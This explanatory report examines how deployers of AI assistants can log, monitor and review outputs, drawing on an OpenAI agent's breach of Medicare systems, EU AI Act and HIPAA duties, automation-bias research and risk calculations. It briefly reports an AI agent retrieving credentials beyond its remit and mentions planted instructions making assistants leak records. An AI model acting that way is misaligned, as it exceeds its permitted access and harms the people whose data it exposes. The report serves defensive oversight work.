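OpenAI found the breach only after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review earlier activity. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August.

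| Stage | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI found the breach of 18 June in its records on about 11 August | 54 days |
| Investigation and notification by OpenAI | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September | 30 days |
| Reading the notice | The agency's security team found the email the following afternoon | About 36 hours |
| Investigation by the agency | The team confirmed the weakness on 15 September | 4 days |
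| Notification within government | The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email | 4 more days |

Detection took longest, and only OpenAI detected the Medicare breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

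Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the review of past activity involved about 50 petabytes of data and 7,000 graphics processors, and cost more than US$500,000 a day. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that expanded monitoring of OpenAI's most capable models as they run adds about a fifth to the computing they need. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and paged staff for urgent review, though nobody outside the company appears to have tested this. A hospital with 300,000 short messages a month will have far lower costs, and staff time will limit how much it can review long before computing does.

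The notice had two faults. OpenAI sent it to a public email address for tips about security weaknesses, which Services Australia's team checked once a day. OpenAI also wrote in it that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but in a later statement it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the notice might have seen no reason to change its credentials.

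Waiting until every fact is certain would be worse. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A sensible first notice separates what the sender has confirmed from what it is still checking, gives a date for the next update, and includes practical advice, such as changing all passwords on the affected server if theft can't yet be ruled out.

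A deployer can prepare for this by exchanging named contacts and phone numbers with its vendor and agreeing notification deadlines in the contract. It should also send a test notice to its own incident address on a Friday evening and check how long a reply takes. Australia may soon set deadlines by law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a government review that recommends considering "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and the government has accepted all of the review's recommendations.

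### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, and systems that triage patients in emergencies. The benefits agency's assistant would probably count as high-risk if it operated in the EU. The hospital's assistant is harder to classify, because it drafts replies about appointments but may affect how quickly a sick patient gets care.

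Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and let deployers monitor how the system operates. For most systems, the article doesn't list specific fields, so a log could satisfy it without containing everything in the table above. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that built the system, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

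Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs that a deployer controls. Deployers must also arrange human oversight, monitor the system, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. A contract that leaves all the logs with the vendor may reduce a deployer's duty to store them, but the deployer must still monitor the system, which is hard without access to the logs.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A deployer that starts logging only then will have no records of what its filter missed before.

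In the United States, the security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) already applies to most hospitals. Its audit standard requires them to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information, and a related provision requires regular review of those records, so a hospital that stores logs and never reads them breaks the rule. But the rule concerns activity such as who opened which record and doesn't mention filter scores or model versions, so a hospital could comply and still be unable to find the woman's message.

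HIPAA also requires a hospital to notify patients of a breach of their health information without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering it. A breach counts as discovered once the hospital knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. If planted instructions cause an AI system to send out patient records and the evidence sits in an unread log, the 60 days may already be running. The deadline applies to leaked information, not to missed emergencies.

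### What confidentiality rules out

Every log field that helps an investigator is also data that someone could steal, leak or demand in court. The risk depends on who can read the log and what they could do with it.

The hospital's log will contain messages about suicidal thoughts, pregnancies and addictions that patients expected a clinician to read. Copying these messages into a second database creates another place they can leak from. The hospital can avoid much of this copying by logging only the score, versions, actions and a reference to the message in the patient's record, where it already has to keep the message. A nurse who has to phone somebody needs to know who the patient is, but staff who look for planted instructions rarely do.

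A company that stores or processes the log for the hospital normally needs a HIPAA contract, called a business associate agreement, which limits how it may use the information. The contract makes sharing the log lawful, but the log can then leak from the company's systems as well as the hospital's.

Law firms that share confidential information with an outsider risk losing lawyer-client privilege as well as secrecy. Privilege generally keeps confidential communications about legal advice out of an opponent's hands. American courts began applying this to AI chats in 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that a criminal defendant could not withhold material about his defence that he had written with Anthropic's Claude. The defendant had used Claude without his lawyers' direction, Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose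 users' data to others, including the authorities.

That same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan refused to order a plaintiff who was representing herself to hand over her ChatGPT material. The court relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Sharing that material usually ends the protection only if it goes to an opponent or to someone likely to pass it to one, and the court regarded ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person.

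The rulings are compatible because they concern different people and partly different protections. Both come from trial courts and do not bind other courts, and neither involved a law firm using a system under a confidentiality contract. Still, the reasoning in *Heppner* gives a firm good reason to avoid any service whose terms let the vendor read or disclose the firm's chats. A firm's own log is safer, but an opponent may still request it, and the firm must then work out which entries are privileged. Storing each client's entries separately makes this easier and prevents a search for one client from exposing another's secrets.

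An agency that handles classified material may run a model on a network with no outside connection. The vendor then receives no traffic, so it can't search for missed threats or send a warning like the one Services Australia received. The agency needs its own cleared staff to run every sweep. It also can't send the vendor an example of a missed threat, since the example may be classified, and the log as a whole may be more sensitive than any single message in it.

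When the vendor learns of a new kind of miss from other customers, it can still write a search for the agency to inspect and run inside its own network. In return, the agency can describe a miss to the vendor in general terms or write an unclassified imitation. Filter updates have to pass the same inspection, so an isolated system may run an older version for months. Its operators should record which version screened each message and rescan old traffic with each new version.

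### Comparing the remedies

Deployers can reduce the conflict between confidentiality and monitoring in several ways, and each makes some misses harder to find.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it costs the search |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer holds the logs | Routine exposure of confidential text to outsiders | The deployer needs staff and software to search them |
| Redaction | Exposure of names and numbers if the log leaks | The search may lose details it needs |
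| Short retention | Theft of, or court orders for, old records | No sweep can reach further back than the limit |
| Restricted access | Curious or dishonest staff | Fewer people can investigate, so sweeps take longer |
| The vendor keeps no data | Leaks from the vendor, and orders for it to hand over records | The vendor cannot look for misses or trace who was affected |

Redaction is the easiest part to get wrong. If the hospital deletes names permanently, staff searching the log later can find a message about chest pain but not the patient who sent it. The hospital can avoid this by replacing each name with a code and keeping the key in a separate system that only a few clinicians can open. The software that removes names is also a classifier and misses some of them, so the hospital should protect a redacted log almost as carefully as the original.

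Retention should depend on how long misses usually take to surface. A 30-day limit would have erased the logs of the Medicare breach before OpenAI found it, while six months would have been enough. But six months would be too short for OpenAI's current review, which Kwon described in October 2026 and which covers activity back to November 2025. A deployer can compromise by deleting the full text after six months and keeping scores, versions, document references and actions for longer. It could still trace which requests used a poisoned document, but it could no longer search old messages for a newly discovered phrase. Medical-records law or a lawsuit may require it to keep some of the text longer.

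A contract under which the vendor keeps no data suits deployers in medicine, law and government, provided that they keep logs themselves. If neither side keeps logs, nobody can search past records for missed threats. The contract should require the vendor to tell its customers about each new kind of missed threat it discovers and give them a search they can run on their own records. The deployer should also check for exceptions to the no-data rule, because some contracts let the vendor keep text that its own safety filter has flagged, which is often the most sensitive text.

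The hospital could reasonably hold the logs itself, replace names with codes, and let two groups search them. Security staff look for planted instructions in the coded logs. A few nurses look for missed emergencies, and can use the key that links codes to names when they need to contact a patient. The system records every search and every use of the key, and someone outside both groups checks these records each month, because a nurse could otherwise read about her neighbour while claiming to look for missed emergencies.

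## Human review

A retrospective sweep helps a patient only if the nurse who reads its results recognises an emergency. Draft-only operation also depends on the clerk who approves each reply. Experiments suggest that reviewers overlook many errors, particularly when an AI system has already written a plausible answer and when real threats are rare. The protection that review gives therefore depends on what reviewers read, how much time they have and whether anyone measures what they catch.

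### Four kinds of review

Staff can review flagged items, all items, a random sample, or only the actions that could do serious harm. myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs* describes the first option. An organisation defines what counts as high-risk, detects it with a content filter, a risk score or a classifier, and sends the flagged outputs to a person. That person can dismiss false alarms but can't catch threats the filter missed, because nobody reads the messages it labelled harmless.

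The other three kinds of human review don't depend on the filter's verdict. A clerk who reads every draft may notice the last line of the woman's message. A random sample is unlikely to include her message, but it can reveal kinds of misses that nobody expected. Requiring a person to approve high-consequence actions can stop some planted instructions, but an ordinary reply offering her Tuesday wouldn't need approval.

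Reviewers also need to see the context of what they are reviewing. The draft offering Tuesday looks fine on its own, so the clerk's screen has to show the woman's message beside it.

### What each kind costs the hospital

The hours are the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes. The table assumes 3 minutes per alert, since a nurse may have to open the patient's record, and 30 seconds per draft. It also assumes the assistant proposes 40 high-consequence actions a day.

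| What staff review | Items a day | Time for each | Hours a day | Can it catch what the filter missed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts from OpenAI's filter | 29 | 3 minutes | 1.5 | No |
| Alerts from Llama Guard | 759 | 3 minutes | 38 | No |
| Every draft | 10,000 | 30 seconds | 83 | Yes |
| A random sample of unflagged messages | 200 | 1 minute | 3.3 | Yes, but with OpenAI's filter only about one threat every 4.6 days |
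| High-consequence actions | 40 | 3 minutes | 2 | Yes, if a planted instruction leads to one |

Ten or eleven clerks could review every draft if each read for a full eight-hour shift, but few people can concentrate for that long. If each reads for four hours, the hospital needs 21 clerks on duty each day. It needs about 29 on the payroll, because messages arrive seven days a week and staff work five.

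Thirty seconds may be too little time to review a draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. It finds that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them, and the time saved was inconsistent. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages, in which the drafts often created more editing work than they saved. If half of the hospital's drafts each needed a minute of editing, the 83 hours would double.

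A hospital that bought an AI assistant to save time will be under pressure to recover the hours clerks spend reviewing its drafts, and the easiest way is for clerks to approve them faster. The records would not show the harm, because a draft approved after five seconds looks the same as one read carefully.

### How often doctors miss errors in AI drafts

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested a situation very close to the hospital's. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending." Four of the drafts contained a false statement or an omission that could harm the patient.

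Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to adequately correct each error in AI-drafted patient messages, and that 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Yet 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

So only a quarter to a third of the physicians dealt properly with any given error. If the hospital's clerks did equally well on the 10.8 threats that OpenAI's filter misses each day, they would catch about three, with some 26 hours of reading for each one caught. The clerks might do better than that, because the physicians knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake, which may have made them less careful. The clerks might also do worse, because they lack medical training and would meet a threat only once in 500 messages, while 22 percent of the physicians'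 drafts contained an error, which gave the physicians far more reason to stay alert.

The usual explanation for such results is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated suggestion too much and discount the evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. A clerk who approves the Tuesday appointment because nothing flagged the chest pain makes an error of omission. A filter can therefore make its own misses harder for people to notice.

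Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so the experiment measures how people respond to bad advice, not how often a real product gives it.

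Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* set out to compare physicians who received erroneous recommendations with physicians who received error-free ones. All had training in AI and could choose whether to use it. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, randomly assigned to the two groups, and graders who did not know who was in which. The psychologists' review reports significant automation bias among physicians in a randomised trial with a state-of-the-art language model. Explanations may not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

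*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial, compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report on the patient with those of doctors who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the doctors who received the report were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. This gives some reason for optimism, but doctors can write in their own words and still miss a chatbot's mistake, and the comparison did not measure how many mistakes they caught.

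### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) show when reviewers are most likely to defer to an AI. They built CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin conditions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

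The assistant, CORA, raised average accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers while abandoning 23 right ones. But a reviewer's job is to resist wrong answers, which is a different skill from accepting good ones. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6 percent).

That average combines two very different situations. When physicians thought none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomize which wrong answers would look well supported, so some of those answers may simply have been more plausible. Even so, the gap is large enough to worry a deployer that adds citations to make its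 assistant's answers easier to check.

### Rare threats are easy to miss

All these experiments contained far more errors than a reviewer would meet at the hospital. This matters because people are worse at finding things that are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, who asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

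Later experiments found the same effect among radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

Searching an image differs from reading a message, and the effect may be weaker in text. But threats at the hospital are much rarer than the targets in Wolfe's hardest condition. With OpenAI's filter, about one unflagged message in 920 contains a threat, so a clerk who reads 120 drafts an hour would see one every 7.7 hours. With Llama Guard, a clerk who reads four hours a day might go three months without seeing a threat, and would then have to recognise one in the vague last line of an appointment request.

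The effect also weakens the review of alerts. About a third of the alerts from OpenAI's filter are real, so a nurse checking them has good reason to take each one seriously. With Llama Guard, only one alert in 38 is real. If nurses mistakenly dismissed a fifth of the real alerts, the hospital would miss about four of the 19.7 threats the filter caught that day.

Several obvious remedies do not work well. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect persisted in earlier studies when researchers made people wait before answering, split each image into two halves, or used eye tracking to show people which parts they had not yet looked at. Filming people as they searched improved their detection overall, but rare targets remained harder to find than common ones. Results for having two people search the same image are mixed,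 and at the hospital a second reading would take another 83 hours a day.

### Lawyers and invented citations

In legal work, language models sometimes cite court cases that do not exist. This is the easiest error of all to check, because anyone with access to a legal database can do it in minutes. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on material an AI system had made up. It also includes a few cases where nobody confirmed the use of AI.

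The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 by late November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't regard the total as high.

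A law firm cannot use these counts to estimate how often its own lawyers would miss an invented case, because the counts include only errors that a court noticed. A hospital that checks only its alerts introduces the same bias. Many of the people involved also had no lawyer to review anything. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict in which 60 percent of the American cases involved people representing themselves.

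Individual cases show more about how review fails. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in New York, 14 of the 60 cases the defence lawyer cited did not exist. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. After the court challenged him about the brief, he filed two more documents with false citations. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a decision on its merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing lawyer who had uncovered the false citations.

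A reviewer may also get the document too late for their approval to offer much protection. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but fined only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute, though he took responsibility for it.

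The errors that remain are becoming harder to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation that they are now often false quotations or misstatements of the law. In LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, 53 percent were invented citations, 26 percent misdescribed a real case and 20 percent were false quotations. A lawyer who checks only that each case exists would miss nearly half of them. Reviewers sometimes need to check more than legal sources. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* concerns police testimony that ChatGPT made up, which a reviewer could have caught only by comparing the filing with the trial record.

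A law firm should have a person open every cited source and check whether it exists, contains the quoted words, and supports the point it is cited for. At five minutes each, the 60 citations in the *Flycatcher* brief would have taken five hours to check.

### The objection to oversight rules

Review is harder for a benefits agency than for a law firm, because caseworkers must judge whether the assistant applied the rules correctly to each person's circumstances. If comparing a draft decision with the file takes ten minutes, checking all 3,000 claims takes 500 hours a month. An agency that can't spare those hours may ask caseworkers to approve each letter after a glance, while telling the public that a human makes every decision.

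In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 40 such policies and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies require. By assuming that they can, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable. The agency and its vendor can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong, while a person who loses her benefits is no better protected. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green makes a similar point about the human checks behind Gmail's spam protection, noting that the overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

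Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is a good test of this objection. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
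- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Once the postponed duties apply, Article 26 will also require the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

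Article 14 goes further than a rule that only requires human review, because it mentions automation bias and requires that reviewers be able to override the system. But it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch and no limit on how many cases they may handle. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard if the bias affects even physicians with AI training. An agency could teach its caseworkers about the bias and give them a way to stop the system, and Green's objection would still apply.

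The reply to Green is that reviewers' performance depends on the task, and that deployers can change the task and measure the result. The benefits agency, for example, doesn't have to check all 3,000 decisions. Suppose caseworkers take a random 100 each month and spend the full ten minutes on each, about 17 hours in total. Since the assistant makes the same mistake in 2 percent of decisions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

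1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

If caseworkers recognised the error only 30 percent of the time, as in the study of patient messages, the chance of discovering it would fall to 45 percent in the first month and reach about 70 percent by the end of the second. Once someone finds one case, they can find the others by searching the log. Sampling works well here because the assistant repeats its mistake, but it would rarely catch an error that affected only one claimant.

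Green's proposal is compatible with this reply. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that evidence supports their planned human oversight, and to submit that justification to public review. The disagreement is then mostly about timing. Someone who trusts design and measurement might let the agency start and improve its review as it goes, whereas Green would require it to prove first that the review works. Requiring proof first is safer when a wrong decision could make someone lose her home, and the agency can do this by testing caseworkers on old claims before the assistant drafts any new ones.

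### Judging before seeing the draft

Having reviewers form their own view before they see the draft can limit automation bias. At the hospital, the software could first show the clerk only the patient's message and ask whether it mentions a new symptom, then show the draft after the clerk answers. If this takes an extra five seconds per message, it adds 14 hours of work a day.

The evidence for having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, yet they still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show whether answering first helped. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both arrangements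 improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

If the clerk's first answer marks a new symptom, the message should go to a nurse, even if the draft then makes the symptom seem unimportant. A clerk who marks nothing at first can still report one later. The hospital can also use the recorded answers to compare how often different clerks notice symptoms, which a list of approved drafts would not show.

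### Workload, escalation and the power to stop

A cap on workload has to limit both speed and hours. At 30 seconds a draft, a clerk who reads for four hours can handle 480. The four-hour limit is a guess, and the hospital should adjust it once it has data on whether clerks catch fewer threats late in a session. The hospital also has to decide in advance what happens on a day with 12,000 messages. Clerks should keep the same pace, and the extra drafts can wait while those patients receive a short notice that the reply will be late, with a number to call if they feel unwell.

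Clerks should not have to decide whether a tight chest is dangerous. An escalation rule would send every message that mentions a new or worsening symptom to a nurse, who opens it within ten minutes and phones the patient if necessary. If nobody opens it in time, the software alerts the nurse in charge. The control described on myctrl.tools includes similar arrangements for flagged outputs, with named reviewers, procedures for complex cases, targets for response times and a record of each decision. The hospital should also apply them to whatever its clerks find. If 300 messages a day mention a new symptom and each takes 3 minutes, such a broad rule would take up 15 hours of nurses' time a day.

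Reviewers need authority over more than the item in front of them. A caseworker who discovers that the assistant counted the sale of a car as income should be able to halt every drafted refusal that involves a one-off payment, without first persuading a manager. The agency can review that decision the next day. It should not rate caseworkers by how many letters they approve, because those who stop to investigate would look slow. The case of the lawyer in Delaware also shows that reviewers can do little with their authority if they lack time, so a firm could require that the person who signs a brief receives it at least a day before the deadline.

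### Seeded tests with feedback

A seeded test puts a harmless imitation of a threat into a reviewer's ordinary work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Becker and colleagues describe an example from airports, Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. Many countries require it. Screeners who spot the fictitious item learn immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

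Seeded tests may also make people better at finding real threats. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried raised the detection of rare targets. They gave people bursts of trials in which targets were common and told them whether they had answered correctly, but this also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues instead scattered the extra targets through the task. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like an L. Each student searched 250 images, a tenth of which contained a T. In one version, another 50 images with a T appeared at random, each followed by feedback. Students in that version found more of the real targets, with no increase in false alarms.

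The benefit did not carry over to other targets. In the second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When all the seeded images contained a T, students became better at finding real Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that the seeds drew students' eyes towards shapes that resembled the seeded letter and did not make them look at more of the image, which may explain the result. A final experiment suggested that seeds work mainly by making a target seem more common, and not through feedback alone.

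The hospital's seeds therefore have to resemble the threats its filter misses. If every seed is an obvious heart attack, clerks may get better at spotting those but remain poor at noticing a vague last line. Nurses and security staff can write new seeds each month based on real misses, using the same categories as the hospital's local test.

If the hospital adds 100 seeds a day, about five for each clerk, reading them will take only 50 minutes in total. But threats and seeds together would still make up little more than 1 percent of the messages, the level at which Wolfe's participants missed 30 percent of the targets. In Becker's first experiment, seeds raised the share of images with a target from 10 to 25 percent. To reach 25 percent, the hospital would have to add about 3,300 seeds a day. With 100, it should expect at most a modest improvement in its clerks' attention.

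A hundred seeds a day give a much more useful measurement. Each clerk sees about 100 of them in 20 working days. If a clerk catches 70, their true catch rate is probably between 60 and 78 percent, which is precise enough to show who needs help. Across all clerks, the hospital gets about 3,000 results a month, so it can calculate recall for each kind of threat. It can also compare recall in the first and fourth hours of a session and set the workload cap accordingly.

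Each seed should come from a fictitious patient, and the software must prevent any reply from leaving the hospital. As soon as the clerk has decided, a notice should identify the seed as a test so that no nurse spends time on it. Staff should know that the hospital uses seeds, but not which messages they are. Clerks who miss a seed should receive training before they face discipline. Clerks who fear punishment will escalate too many messages, and if they wrongly escalated 1 percent, nurses would have another five hours of work a day.

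If clerks still miss most of the vague symptoms after these changes, the hospital should stop counting their review as a compensating control for patients in danger. It could instead use the message form to ask every patient whether they have a new symptom today, and alert a nurse to each "yes" before the assistant drafts anything.

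## Calculating the risk that remains

A hospital that knows roughly what its filter misses and what its other controls catch can estimate its residual risk, the harm it should still expect with every control in place:

expected harm = number of threats × share that pass every control × harm per threat

OpenAI's filter misses 54 percent of the 15 patients in danger who write to the hospital each day. Suppose clerks read every draft and overlook 40 percent of the cases the filter misses. Both controls then miss 0.54 × 0.40, or 21.6 percent, of the patients, which is 3.24 a day. If one in 50 of them suffers a lasting injury because of the delay, the hospital should expect about 24 such injuries a year.

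Planted instructions need a separate calculation, because adding the two results would mean deciding how many leaked records are as bad as one untreated heart attack.

### When miss rates can be multiplied

Multiplying 0.54 by 0.40 is valid only if the two controls fail independently, meaning that clerks are as good at spotting the emergencies the filter missed as the ones it caught. That is unlikely, because both tend to catch the obvious emergencies and miss the vague ones. Clerks may miss 40 percent of emergencies on average, but the hospital needs their miss rate for the emergencies the filter missed, which is probably higher.

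Two miss rates alone allow a wide range of results. Ray gives limits for a system that blocks whatever at least one of its automated judges flags, and the same arithmetic applies to a filter and a clerk. The share of threats that both miss can't be more than the smaller miss rate, or less than the sum of the two rates minus 100 percent (zero if that is negative). For miss rates of 54 and 40 percent, the limits are zero and 40 percent. The hospital could therefore fail between 0 and 6 of its 15 patients a day, depending on how often both controls miss the same threat.

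### Layer-of-protection analysis

Engineers trying to prevent fires and explosions at chemical plants face the same problem, and many use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). *LOPA*, a summary from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes it as a simplified technique that uses order-of-magnitude estimates and examines one pair of cause and consequence at a time.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British report written after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, applies LOPA to a petrol tank that overflows. The analyst lists every fault that could start an overflow and estimates how often each occurs. The analyst then multiplies each frequency by the probability that every protection layer fails when needed, and by the probability that people are then hurt. Finally, the analyst adds up the results and compares the total with a target. The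 formula is the same as the hospital's, except that it sums over several causes.

Under the British report's definition, a protection layer must be effective, independent of the other layers and of the initial fault, and auditable, meaning that someone keeps checking that it still works. To be effective, a layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do, and act in time, so an alarm alone is only part of a layer.

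By this standard, the hospital's filter is also only part of a layer. The complete layer consists of the alert, the nurse who opens it and the phone call that reaches the patient in time. When an alarm runs through a plant's ordinary control system, the report allows the analyst to assume at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which means assuming that the response fails at least one time in ten. A hospital that assumes its nurses handle every alert correctly is therefore assuming a lower failure rate than the report allows for a fuel depot.

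The report treats people's checks on each other's work with equal scepticism. If both people rely on the same faulty information, the check has no benefit, and the first person may take less care because they expect a second check. The report therefore advises the analyst to claim no reduction in risk unless there is a good reason to think the checker would notice an error that the first person missed. The hospital's clerks can meet this test only if they see the patient's message as well as the draft.

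Real analyses often fail these tests. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, funded by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, examined analyses by fuel-storage companies and found errors that included optimistic figures for human reliability, counting the benefit of human tasks twice, and ignoring failures with a common cause. Many layers are also only "almost" independent, as *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) puts it, because they share an electricity supply or a component. For such cases, *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends using fault tree analysis instead, which traces how combinations of failures lead to an accident.

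The method is even harder to apply to planted instructions, because somebody writes them on purpose. Past frequencies are a poor guide to future attacks, since an attacker can reword a failed attempt and will look for text that gets past several controls at once. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) extends the analysis to security failures and does not assume that a plant's control system and safety system fail independently.

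### Correcting for shared causes

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause defeats several controls. The most widely used way to include it in a calculation is the beta-factor model, according to Rahimi and Rausand (2013), in *Monitoring human and organizational factors influencing common-cause failures of safety-instrumented system*. Beta (β) is the fraction of a control's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. For two identical controls that each fail with probability q:

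chance that both fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If each control fails 5 percent of the time and β is zero, both fail 0.25 percent of the time. If β is 10 percent, both fail 0.70 percent of the time, nearly three times as often, and shared causes account for most of these joint failures.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, likewise finds that even a small shared cause can dominate the combined risk when the separate failure probabilities are small. The correction therefore matters most for deployers with good controls. As a remedy, the paper describes using controls that depend on different measurements and technologies. A form on which every patient answers questions about new symptoms is such a control, because it doesn't depend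 on anyone noticing a vague sentence.

Values of β for industrial equipment are fairly low. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, reports that many plants use 1 to 5 percent when they follow good engineering practice. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital controls in nuclear power plants, uses a scoring method that gives 30 percent for the worst possible answers. The evidence for these values is limited. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems* notes that few people outside the nuclear industry had studied such failures systematically in the field.

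A hospital should not use the low figures for shared failures. Two pressure sensors that wear out will usually do so at different times, but a filter and a clerk read the same vague sentence and may both miss the threat in it. Shared failures could easily make up a larger part of their total.

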